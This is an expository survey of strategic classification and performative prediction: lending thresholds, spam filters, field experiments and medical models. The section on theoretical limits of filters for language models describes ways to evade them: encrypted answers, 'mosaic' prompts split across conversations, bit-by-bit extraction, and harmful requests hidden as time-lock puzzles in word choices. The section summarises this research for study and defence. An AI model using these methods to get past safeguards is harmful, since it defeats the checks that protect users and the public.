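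A lender that only retrains never reaches the performatively optimal bar of 650. With the bar at 600, it sees a pile of applicants at exactly 600, almost all of whom default, so it raises the bar to 601. The pile moves to 601, and the lender raises the bar again. The lender stops at 625, the performatively stable bar, because the pile there holds 2,500 bad borrowers and 2,600 good ones, and rejecting it would do more harm than good.

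Ordinary regret does not reflect the difference, because no other bar would have done better on the data the lender saw at 625. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) therefore uses Stackelberg regret, which compares the deployer's results with those of the best fixed rule, given how people would have responded to that rule. The lender's Stackelberg regret at 625 is 2,500 errors per round.

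Finding the best rule is easy for some kinds of cost. Hardt and colleagues study "separable" costs, where the cost of a move is one score for the new position minus a different score for the old one, or zero if that is negative. People then need to consider only the accepted position with the lowest first score, so the deployer can rank positions by that score and use labeled examples to choose a cutoff. For general costs, even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) explain that most methods assume linear rules because people's best responses to non-linear rules are hard to compute, and they offer a way to compute them.

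### Gaming and real improvement

In the lender example, effort raises scores without making anyone more likely to repay. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate this kind of gaming from improvement by looking at the outcome Y:

I(f) = (average Y after people respond to f) − (average Y before)

A classifier encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. For example, suppose a software company favors job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired become better engineers. But if skilled people tend to contribute more and don't gain skill by doing so, contributing more does not make applicants more skilled. Both explanations fit the correlation in the company's old data.

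A classifier can encourage improvement without using any feature that causes the outcome. An exam score doesn't cause skill, but applicants may study to raise it. They become more skilled if studying is the easiest way to get a higher score, but not if getting leaked answers is easier. The deployer therefore has to know both what causes the outcome and how hard each response is for applicants. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which, because a reliable method for designing such classifiers could also be used to discover those causal relationships.

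A deployer that does know the causes might use a rule based only on causal features. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which such a rule makes no errors after people respond. Suppose borrowers repay if their income plus family help totals at least $40,000, and family help is either nothing or $10,000. The lender can't see family help, so it can't tell whether applicants earning between $30,000 and $40,000 will repay.

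Suppose a lender requires an income of $40,000 and applicants can raise their incomes by up to $10,000. Everyone in the uncertain range, from $30,000 to $40,000, then meets the requirement and repays. Applicants below $30,000 can't meet it and wouldn't have repaid. If applicants can raise their incomes by up to $15,000, more of them qualify, and they all repay too. But if they can raise them by only $5,000, the lender wrongly refuses applicants who earn $32,000 and would have repaid with family help.

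A lender might also count a diploma in an applicant's favor, because people with family help are more likely to have one. That would improve accuracy on old data, but applicants could then get diplomas without becoming better able to repay.

The theorem requires that the hidden factor matters only within a limited range and that people can leave that range. When the hidden factor matters everywhere, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result. A causal rule trained on data from before people responded has a limited loss afterward, while a rule that also uses merely correlated features can do arbitrarily badly. The causal rule is safer but ignores useful information. In their simulations with two features, the best rule gave less weight to the correlated feature as people became willing to spend more on responding. The simulated data came from the assumed causal model, so the results don't show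 how often real lending meets the conditions.

The argument about social burden also changes when applicants can improve, because it assumed that effort leaves outcomes unchanged. Góis and colleagues find that applicants lose in the short term when a lender starts to anticipate their responses, because fewer get approved. In the long term they can gain if wrong approvals harm them enough, as when a borrower gets a home loan, defaults and loses the home.

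The deployer may not know whether people will game the classifier or genuinely improve. Under the assumptions of *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, a rule designed for pure gaming comes closer to the best rule for improvement than a rule that ignores responses does. But *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) describes earlier work as showing that no classifier can by itself stop people from gaming when gaming is easier than genuine effort. Its model instead gives people a series of tests with rising difficulty and rewards, so what they do at one level affects their later chances.

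### Exact responses make the data jump

With the lender's bar at 625, scores spike at 625 and nobody scores between 575 and 624. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that perfectly informed people who respond optimally always produce a jump like this if they respond at all, because each person either moves exactly to the boundary or stays put. Differences in how hard it is for people to move affect only who moves.

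Real data often look smoother. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to US credit scores from 2003, whose distribution showed no jump at 620, the cutoff lenders commonly used for their best loan rates. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the passing scores, because teachers raised the marks of students who had just missed them. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. Teachers knew the cutoff and controlled the marks, but students had only rough control over their results.

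Predictions about retraining are also fragile when they assume exact responses. Suppose 10% of the lender's applicants never change their scores. The bar again climbs one point at a time from 600, but at 624 the lender sees that it is refusing good borrowers between 600 and 623 who didn't respond. On the current data, raising the bar to 625 would refuse 2,500 good borrowers, while lowering it to 600 would approve 2,340 bad ones, so the lender lowers it to 600. Applicants from 550 to 599 then move up, and the climb starts again.

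Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable bar exists in such a setting if any share of people, however small, never responds. The convergence condition on ε doesn't apply, because the lender minimizes a count of errors, which is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

In the "noisy response" model, each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Suppose the bar is 600 and an applicant has a score of 570. If she believes the bar is 590, she moves to 590 and is refused. If she believes it is 615, she goes 15 points too far, and if she believes it is 625, she doesn't try. As a result, the spike of scores at the bar spreads out and the gap below it fills in.

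If the errors have standard deviation σ, moving the bar from θ to θ′ changes the share of people in any range of scores by at most |θ − θ′|/(2σ). With σ = 20, raising the bar by 2 points changes any such share by at most 5 percentage points. Because the data now change smoothly with the bar, Jagadeesan and colleagues can prove that a locally stable rule exists, meaning one that no small adjustment would improve on the data the rule itself produces. This holds even when some people never respond. In their simulations, noise greatly reduced the oscillation, and both the best bar and the social burden were lower than under exact responses. A deployer that assumes people game the rule perfectly may therefore set the bar too high.

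### Opponents who want the model to fail

A lender and a good borrower both gain from a loan, but a spammer gains only when the filter fails. Hardt and colleagues write that early work on adversarial learning used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and they cite a 2004 paper by Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and others. They consider such games a poor fit for school admissions, where a good student and a good college both benefit.

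In the adversarial classification game, the filter's designer has to anticipate how a spammer can get past the filter at the lowest cost. Suppose a filter gives 4 points for a link and 3 for a drug's name, and blocks messages with 5 points or more. A spam message with both scores 7 and is blocked. If it got through, the spammer would expect to earn $10 from it, or $8 with the drug's name misspelled, since some readers wouldn't recognize the name. Without the link, the message would earn nothing. The spammer therefore misspells the name, which lowers the score to 4, and the message gets through.

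A filter designed with this in mind also gives 3 points for the misspelling. The spammer then tries the next easiest change, such as putting the name in a picture. If the filter instead blocks every message with a link, disguising the name no longer helps the spammer, but genuine newsletters are blocked too. The filter works best when it uses features that spammers can't easily give up and that genuine senders rarely need.

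Hardt and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function that estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. The filter was more accurate than a standard classifier even when the cost estimates were substantially wrong and spammers did little gaming. A standard classifier does better when there is no gaming, so they also tried hybrids of the two, which often gave a good balance.

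### Training against the worst case

Robust training replaces the attacker's costs with a fixed limit on what the attacker can change. It chooses the model's parameters θ by the min-max objective:

min over θ of E_{(x, y)} [ max over a in A of ℓ((x + a, y); θ) ]

The set A contains the changes the attacker may make, such as changing each pixel of an image by up to 3%. For each example, the inner maximization finds the change a that most increases the model's loss. The outer minimization adjusts the model to reduce its average loss on these altered examples.

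For a linear classifier, the inner maximization can be solved exactly. Suppose a model adds up three features with weights 2, −1 and 1, and accepts an input if the total is above 0. An input scores 0.5, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. The attacker can lower the score by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.4, so the model still accepts the input. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, the score can fall by up to 0.8, which is enough for the model to reject the input.

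The objective doesn't cover any attack outside A. A small rotation of an image can change many pixels by far more than 3%, so training against small pixel changes doesn't guarantee robustness to rotation. Even inside A, the worst change to a neural network's input is usually too hard to compute exactly, so developers search for a damaging one. If the search misses a stronger attack, the model doesn't train against it, and the measured robustness is too high. Text has no obvious A, because a spammer can word the same offer in endless ways.

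The order of moves matters as well. For any loss L that the defender wants to lower and the attacker wants to raise,

max over a of min over θ of L(θ, a) ≤ min over θ of max over a of L(θ, a)

The defender moves last on the left, and the attacker moves last on the right. Suppose a mail filter has time to check only links or only attachments, and a spammer can use either. If the spammer knows the filter's choice, he uses the other route and always succeeds. If the spammer has to choose first, the filter always catches the message. If the filter chooses at random for each message and keeps the result secret, the spammer succeeds half the time.

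A deployed model is usually in the weaker position because it stays fixed between repairs while attackers experiment.

Moving first can be an advantage. The lender that commits to 650 does better than the one that reacts to each round of data and ends up at 625, because applicants respond predictably and the lender can use this to shape what they do. How fast people respond can also matter. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a model in which people take time to adapt, and the game settles into one of two outcomes depending on whether the deployer acts proactively or reactively.

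### How persistence beats a low success rate

Because K independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, a small p offers little protection against a large K:

| Chance of success per try | Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.01%, after a tenfold repair | 1,000 | about 10% |
| 0.01%, after a tenfold repair | 10,000 | 63% |

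When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product pK. If a repair cuts p to a tenth, attackers can therefore cancel its effect by trying ten times as often, which may be easy if a program sends the messages.

The calculation changes if the attacker learns from failures. Suppose the chance of success rises in proportion to the number of tries, so that the tenth try is ten times as likely to succeed as the first. If the first try has a 0.1% chance, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within about 44 tries. If the first try has a 0.01% chance, reaching 63% takes about 141 tries. The same tenfold repair now only about triples the number of tries needed.

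Repeated tries at the same goal can also fail together. Suppose one goal in ten is vulnerable, with a 1% chance of success per try, and the other nine are impossible. The average chance per try is 0.1%, but after 1,000 tries the attacker has succeeded on only about 10% of goals, and further tries add almost nothing. If every goal had an independent 0.1% chance on each try, the attacker would have succeeded on about 63%. The average success rate per try is the same in both cases, but repeating the same attack many times against each goal would help a defender distinguish them.

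An attacker who pays c per try and succeeds with probability p spends c/p on average for each success, so attacking is profitable only if a success is worth more than that. If tries cost 10 cents and a repair lowers p from 0.1% to 0.01%, the average cost of a success rises from $100 to $1,000. The repair makes the attack unprofitable if a success is worth $500. If tries cost 1 cent, a success costs only $100 on average even after the repair, and the attack is still profitable.

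### Theoretical limits on filters

Developers often use separate filters to block harmful requests to a language model or harmful answers from it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why filters that judge content by its meaning can't be perfect.

Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. A filter therefore can't always tell whether code that a model reads or writes is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory, but note that recognizing malware is also hard in practice.

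A user can also ask a model to encrypt its answer with a method the user can reverse. The user can then recover a harmful answer that a filter without the method can't decrypt. Almost any harmless-looking text could be an encrypted harmful answer, so a filter that must block every such answer has to block everything or nothing. This proof assumes that the model can encrypt reliably. Models often make mistakes on such tasks, though fewer when they can run code. The proof covers filters that see only the answer, and a filter that also sees the request might detect the encryption instructions.

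The remaining argument is the "mosaic prompt", in which a user splits a forbidden task into harmless parts, requests each in a separate conversation and assembles the results. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, can be built from functions that each have ordinary uses. Even if a filter permits only "yes" and "no", a user can extract a forbidden answer one bit at a time. A 1,000-character answer at 8 bits per character would take 8,000 questions. But the user must know how to divide the task and combine the parts, and a user who knows that may gain little from the model.

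Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast filter on requests can work. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many machines working at once. The attack works as follows:

1. Anyone writing an ordinary sentence makes many arbitrary choices between equally natural words. The attacker uses these choices to encode a puzzle that contains a harmful request, so the prompt looks like an innocent one.
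2. The model recovers the puzzle from the word choices, solves it and follows the request.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model, so it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The result assumes that such puzzles exist, a common assumption in cryptography, and that the filter cannot access the model's internal workings. It also requires a model that decodes hidden messages and obeys them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may be "contrived", but note that weaknesses that first seemed artificial have led to real attacks, including a 2016 theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

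They also prove that for any model, there is another whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell those answers apart from the original model's. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. For this result, they construct both the second model and the standard of harm.

These theorems rule out a filter that works for every model, but they don't show that a particular commercial model has the weakness. They assume the filter is much faster than the model, which is realistic because running a second model of equal size roughly doubles the computation. A developer could accept the extra computation, but Ball and colleagues reply that a filter as capable as the model would itself need checking. They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, not only filters around it.

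### Making attacks cost more than they yield

An imperfect filter can still stop attackers who want money if it makes each successful attack cost more than it earns. None of the impossibility results establishes how much an attack costs. Glukhov and colleagues themselves recommend treating harmful outputs as a security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

Monitoring can raise the cost of an attack without lowering its chance of success. An attacker who pays 1 cent per try and succeeds 0.01% of the time spends an average of $100 per success. If each try also carries a 1% risk of losing an account that costs $50 to replace, the average cost rises to 51 cents per try and $5,100 per success, so an attacker who earns $500 from a success would stop.

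This defense is weaker when attackers can reuse a successful attack. If an attack that worked once also works on 99 other victims, it is worth $50,000 and is profitable again, unless the defender notices and fixes the weakness first. A government or a group with a political aim may also value one success at far more than the defender can make it spend.

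## Measuring how people respond to a model

To apply the theory, a developer needs to know how many people will change their behavior because of a model, and by how much. The developer can compare the data from before and after a deployment, but the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime.

Suppose a lender switches all 100 of its branches to a new model in January, and its default rate rises from 5% to 7% over the year. Unemployment also rose that year, so the lender can't tell how much of the increase came from the model. If it had instead given the new model to 50 branches picked at random and kept the old one in the rest, both groups would have faced the same economy. If the default rate was then 7% under the new model and 6.5% under the old one, the lender could estimate that the new model added half a percentage point and that the other 1.5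 points would have happened anyway.

A lender that doesn't want to withhold a better model for long can use a staggered rollout. It might switch ten branches a month in random order and compare those that have switched with those still waiting. In the same month, it can also compare branches that have used the model for five months with branches that have used it for one, to see whether the effect grows. After the last branch switches, no branches are left without the model to compare against.

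Both designs measure the effect of replacing one particular model with another. To estimate the whole distribution map, the lender has to try several models, for example by giving open credit lines a different weight in each group of branches.

The lender also has to decide whether to randomize by applicant or by branch. If it assigned models to individual applicants, friends could tell each other what they learned, and someone scored by the old model might respond to the new one. Assigning models to whole branches reduces this problem, but the lender then compares 100 branches instead of thousands of people, so chance differences matter more.

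### A phone-based score in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer digital credit through apps that score people on how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested how people manipulate such scores. Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people based on that use. The study covered 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who could keep the app for about 16 weeks.

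Each week the researchers randomly assigned every participant a "challenge". In control weeks, no payment depended on phone use. In other weeks, the app paid for one behavior, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. For every cent offered per text, participants sent about 25 more texts a week. A cent for each person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones. Participants at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

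The team used these measurements to design a scoring rule that anticipates manipulation. In their model, the change in a behavior equals the reward per action divided by a figure for how hard that behavior is to change. High earners in the sample sent fewer texts, so a standard method produced a rule that deducted 0.395 cents per text. The figure for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts that people who know this rule will send 0.395/0.035 ≈ 11 fewer texts a week. The team's rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which should lead people to send about 3 fewer texts a week. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to change.

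In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly varied the scoring rule and whether participants saw it. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars, pooled over three target characteristics. The average payout was about $3.

| Scoring rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Increase |
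|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 | 23% |
| Manipulation-aware | 3.80 | 4.31 | 13% |

The disclosed manipulation-aware rule had an error 8% higher than the hidden standard rule. Björkegren and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on how much transparency increases error, because people may also work out a hidden rule. They had predicted a limit of 4% using only the measured costs of manipulation. That was half the actual figure, but a lender can make such a prediction without disclosing its rule, whereas a lender that discloses its rule to a few applicants can't stop it from spreading. The team also asked 177 people, from academics to online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. They overestimated how easy manipulation was, but the costs implied by their guesses had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

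The evidence on complete scoring rules is weaker than the evidence on single payments. Each error in the table comes from only 216 to 252 weekly results, and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. Participants who saw the standard income rule made about 12 more calls (standard error 9) and sent 16 fewer texts (standard error 15). The rule rewarded both changes, but they could be due to chance. Participants who knew only the goal made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, but these changes could also be due to chance. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of the noisy responses that models of perfectly informed people leave out.

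### Listeners who try to steer recommendations

Music and video platforms learn people's tastes from what they like, skip and finish. The platforms usually assume that a "like" depends on the song and not on the algorithm that chose it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657. Each participant had two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so nothing a participant did could change the next song.

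The researchers varied only what they told people. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. Separately, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the general public's taste.

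Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants with no information fell in between. The researchers didn't mention likes in the instructions about listening time, so participants weren't just doing what the researchers had described. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

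But if people were steering their own recommendations, knowing which signal counts should have had the largest effect on those who expected recommendations. The experiment found no clear sign of this. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants brought habits from other platforms, where they assume that likes count. Some may also have wanted to help the study by giving the feedback it seemed to use. Either way, the data depended on what people believed about the algorithm.

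In a survey afterward, about 47% described steering the algorithms they use in daily life. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. The 47% figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them.

Steering also makes platforms' own experiments harder to interpret. Suppose a platform randomly gives some users a new algorithm, and they click "like" more often. They may prefer its suggestions, or they may dislike the suggestions and be trying to correct them. Randomization shows that the algorithm caused the extra likes, but not which explanation is right.

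### Users who rewrite their prompts

People also adapt to models that generate content. *Prompt adaptation* means changing the instructions given to a model as the model changes. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes a December 2023 experiment in which 2,059 people tried to reproduce a target image with an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which system they had, so its reputation couldn't affect what they wrote.

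If people get closer to the target with the newer model, the gain may come partly from better drawing and partly from better prompts. Running the old model's prompts through the new model separates the two. In an invented example, prompts written for the old model score 60 on that model and 66 on the new one, while prompts written for the new model score 70 on the new one. Then 6 points of the gain come from the model and 4 from users' prompts. A developer who tests a new model only on logged prompts would miss those 4 points. The measurement is harder if the system silently rewrites prompts, because a log of rewritten prompts doesn't show what users typed.

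### Search results and performative power

The order of search results affects what people click, and a search company can change that order at will. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) set out to measure how far a search engine can steer web traffic this way. Their browser extension, PowerMeter, imitates an update to the search algorithm by randomly rearranging the results participants see. This happens in participants' own browsers, so outside researchers can run the test without the search company's cooperation. They analyzed tens of thousands of clicks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the case study is the European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google's comparison shopping service.

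The quantity they estimate is performative power, which *Performative Power* (2022) introduced. It is the most that a firm could change people's behavior, on average, by any action open to it:

P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people, and F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as different orderings of results. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f. The function "dist" measures the difference between the two, for example in clicks.

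Nobody can test every possible action, but the effect of any single action is a lower bound on the maximum effect. *Performative Power* uses a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam as an example. They found that showing an ad in the top slot instead of the next one down produced 0.0048 more clicks per showing, an increase of about 21% over the lower slot's average of 0.0233. Performative power over ad clicks is therefore at least 0.0048.

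Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this kind of bound assumes that what one person sees doesn't change what another clicks. A small bound also doesn't prove that the firm has little power, because swapping two neighboring results for some users is a mild action, and the firm could rearrange whole pages for everyone.

### Learning from recorded predictions

Experiments cost money, and a developer may already have years of records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when such records are enough to measure how people respond to a model's predictions. It considers predictions that change a person's outcome but not their features, for example when a high interest rate makes default more likely.

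Suppose a borrower's chance of default is a base risk plus half the predicted risk. If the old model predicted 10% and a new one predicts 20%, the borrower's actual risk rises by 5 percentage points. A forecast based only on the borrower's features and the old records will be 5 points too low.

The proposed remedy is to train a further model that takes both the features x and the recorded prediction ŷ as inputs and forecasts the outcome Y. It should estimate

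M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

The "do" means that someone sets the prediction to ŷ, whatever the features are. A lender who knew M could plug in a new model's predictions to estimate defaults before deploying the model.

A deployed model usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Suppose a model predicted a 30% chance of default for every borrower with high debts and 10% for every borrower with low debts, and 35% of the first group and 15% of the second defaulted. Debt alone might explain the 20-point gap, or debt and the predictions might each explain 10 points. The records fit both explanations equally well, and more records of the same kind won't settle the question.

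Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that the effect can be recovered under any of three conditions:

- **The predictions contain some randomness.** A lender might add noise to protect privacy, for example. Similar borrowers then get different predictions, much as in an experiment.
- **The predictions take only a few values.** If the lender only labels people "low risk" or "high risk", borrowers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical. If true risk changes smoothly with the features, a jump in defaults at the cutoff must come from the label.
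- **The deployed model is more complicated than the direct link between features and outcomes.** Its predictions then have bumps that the features alone wouldn't produce. If outcomes have the same bumps, the predictions caused them.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because the developer has to assume how simple the true relationship is. All three conditions require a record of the predictions, which many datasets omit. The method also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own prediction, and it doesn't cover applicants who change their features to get a better score.

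### Detecting model-caused drift

Drift is a change in a continuous stream of data. Ordinary drift detectors can signal a change but can't tell whether the model caused it. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a method that runs a small experiment on the stream. It replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern and reverses the pattern at regular intervals.

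Suppose a video site promotes clips that its model predicts will be popular. To test whether promotion changes what creators upload, a detector labels clips under a minute "popular" and longer ones "unpopular" for 1,000 uploads, then swaps the labels for the next 1,000. If creators copy whatever the site promotes, short clips will become more common before the swap and rarer after it. A general fashion for short clips would continue after the swap. The detector compares the first and last 100 uploads in each period and uses a statistical test to check whether the kinds of clips the site promotes become more common.

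Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 items each. Longer periods made model-caused drift easier to detect, because the feedback had more time to build up. In streams without such drift, the method raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. The researchers consider this promising, but the upper end is far above the 1% threshold they set for the statistical test. They also tried the method on three datasets with artificial feedback added, so its performance on naturally occurring feedback is unknown.

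The detector requires deliberately arbitrary predictions. A video site may accept that, but a hospital couldn't assign triage levels this way. The site could limit the harm by applying the pattern to a random share of uploads and using its usual model for the rest, but in the simulations the detection rate fell as that share shrank.

### When the model and the outside world both change the data

Lee and Zrnic prove that when a share α of the data comes from a source that doesn't react to the model, retraining can converge despite a stronger response from the rest. The basic convergence theorem requires the ratio εβ/γ to be below 1. With the data that doesn't react, this ratio becomes r = (1 − α)εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1.2, the original theorem gives no guarantee, but if at least a quarter of the data comes from the source that doesn't react, r is at most 0.9.

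The outside source can also move the stable model from one round to the next. Each retraining cuts the deployed model's distance to the current stable model to at most r times its previous value. If the stable model then moves by Δ each round, the deployed model eventually lags by at most Δ/(1 − r). This bound is 2Δ when r is 0.5 and 10Δ when r is 0.9, so a strong response to the model also makes outside changes harder to follow.

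A developer can estimate the effect of a new model separately from outside changes by keeping the old model in place for a random group. Outside changes affect both groups, so the difference between them on the same date shows the effect of the new model. The change over time in the old-model group shows the effect of outside changes, provided that its members have finished adapting to the old model.

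Lee and Zrnic also analyze methods that deliberately vary the deployed model to learn how the data change in response. These methods can track the best model, not just the stable one, but their guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of parameters. A developer would therefore learn little from varying a model with thousands of parameters unless they limited the search to a few of them.

Feedback also increases the amount of data needed. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies prediction sets, which list the possible outcomes for a case and should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the paper, L is the most the probability of any event can change per unit change in the model. To get equally reliable sets once retraining has settled, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as without feedback,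 which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee useful sets in every case.

In the lending example, L is the effect of getting a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by the peak density of applicants' scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a loan changes the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points, and the most crowded 0.01-wide band of scores holds 5% of applicants. The density there is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so L is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the lender needs about four times as much data.

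### Simulated respondents

Instead of recruiting people, researchers could ask a language model how people would respond. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared the best responses that theory predicts with responses based on advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings: hiring, loans, personal income, law school admission and public assistance. The theoretical agents used an approximation of the scoring rule, while the advised agents didn't see the rule and divided their effort exactly as the language model recommended.

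In most settings, the advised agents raised their scores and their real qualifications about as much, on average, as the theoretical agents did. GPT-5's advice did better than the theory in two settings. Individual responses differed more, because the language models spread effort more evenly across features. Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model may be a reasonable stand-in for people who take advice from language models.

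But the study had no human participants, and real people may ignore advice, follow only part of it or run out of time. The researchers also chose how much each unit of effort changes each feature. In the loan setting, the same effort changed the number of open credit lines four times as much as it changed monthly income. Björkegren and colleagues needed a field experiment to measure the costs of changing features. The prompts also told the language models to weigh costs against rewards, as the theory assumes people do, which may explain some of the agreement.

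Another reason for caution is that participants in Kenya who didn't know the rule tended to move in the wrong direction, while the simulated people, who didn't know it either, did about as well as the theory predicts. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since most people know that paying off debt helps a loan application but few would guess that sending texts lowers an income score. The simulation still shows what advice a person might get from these language models. Xie and colleagues leave the comparison with human responses to future studies.

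### What short experiments miss

All four experiments on people measured responses over short periods. A challenge in Kenya lasted a week, a listening session lasted five minutes, and the image study collected its data in eight days. PowerMeter recorded reactions to individual pages of search results. But over months or years, borrowers trade tips, companies sell advice, and some people get a degree or pay off their debts. A web search by Björkegren and colleagues suggested that over 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score".

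The Kenyan team tried to speed up this learning by holding focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behavior and discussing such methods with participants at enrollment. This may imitate the spread of known tricks, but not the invention of new ones, such as software that sends texts automatically.

A short experiment can also overstate the long-run response, because people may lose interest once a challenge is no longer new. The stakes are usually lower too, and a few dollars a week may not motivate people as much as a loan that pays for a business. The early trend can also mislead. In the example from Brown and colleagues, the first response was less than half of the full one.

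What happens when a few people respond to a model may also differ from what happens when everyone does. A shop that rewrites its website to suit a search engine may rise in the results, but if all its competitors do the same, all the shops may stay where they were, and the search engine has a less informative signal.

Running the experiment for longer captures more of these effects, but it also gives the comparison group more time to learn from everyone else. The researchers in Kenya never gave participants a hidden rule for a goal once those participants had seen a disclosed rule for it, but they couldn't stop participants from talking to one another. Randomizing whole towns would reduce this leakage, but an experiment in ten towns has only ten independent units, however many people live in them.

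## Records from medicine, schools, welfare and policing

Hospitals, schools, welfare offices and police forces have acted on scores for years, longer and at higher stakes than most experiments allow. But their records seldom include a comparison group, so researchers often have to rely on models and simulations instead.

### A harmful model that still ranks patients well

Medical prediction models estimate a patient's chance of an outcome, such as surviving for six months. Researchers usually judge them by discrimination, meaning how well they rank patients, which is commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient who had the outcome a higher score than a random patient who didn't, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

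*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients after deployment while its AUC stays the same or even rises. In one example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these are the patients radiotherapy helped, because fast-growing tumors respond better to it.

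Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has 100 patients of each kind and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors.

| Tumor | Six-month survivors when everyone is treated | Six-month survivors under the model's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 (no longer treated) |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares. The share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors rises from 60 of 100 to 60 of 80, and the share of patients who died who had fast-growing tumors rises from 60 of 100 to 80 of 120. The AUC therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.71, while 20 more patients die within six months. Withholding the treatment widened the gap between the groups' survival rates, which made survivors easier to identify.

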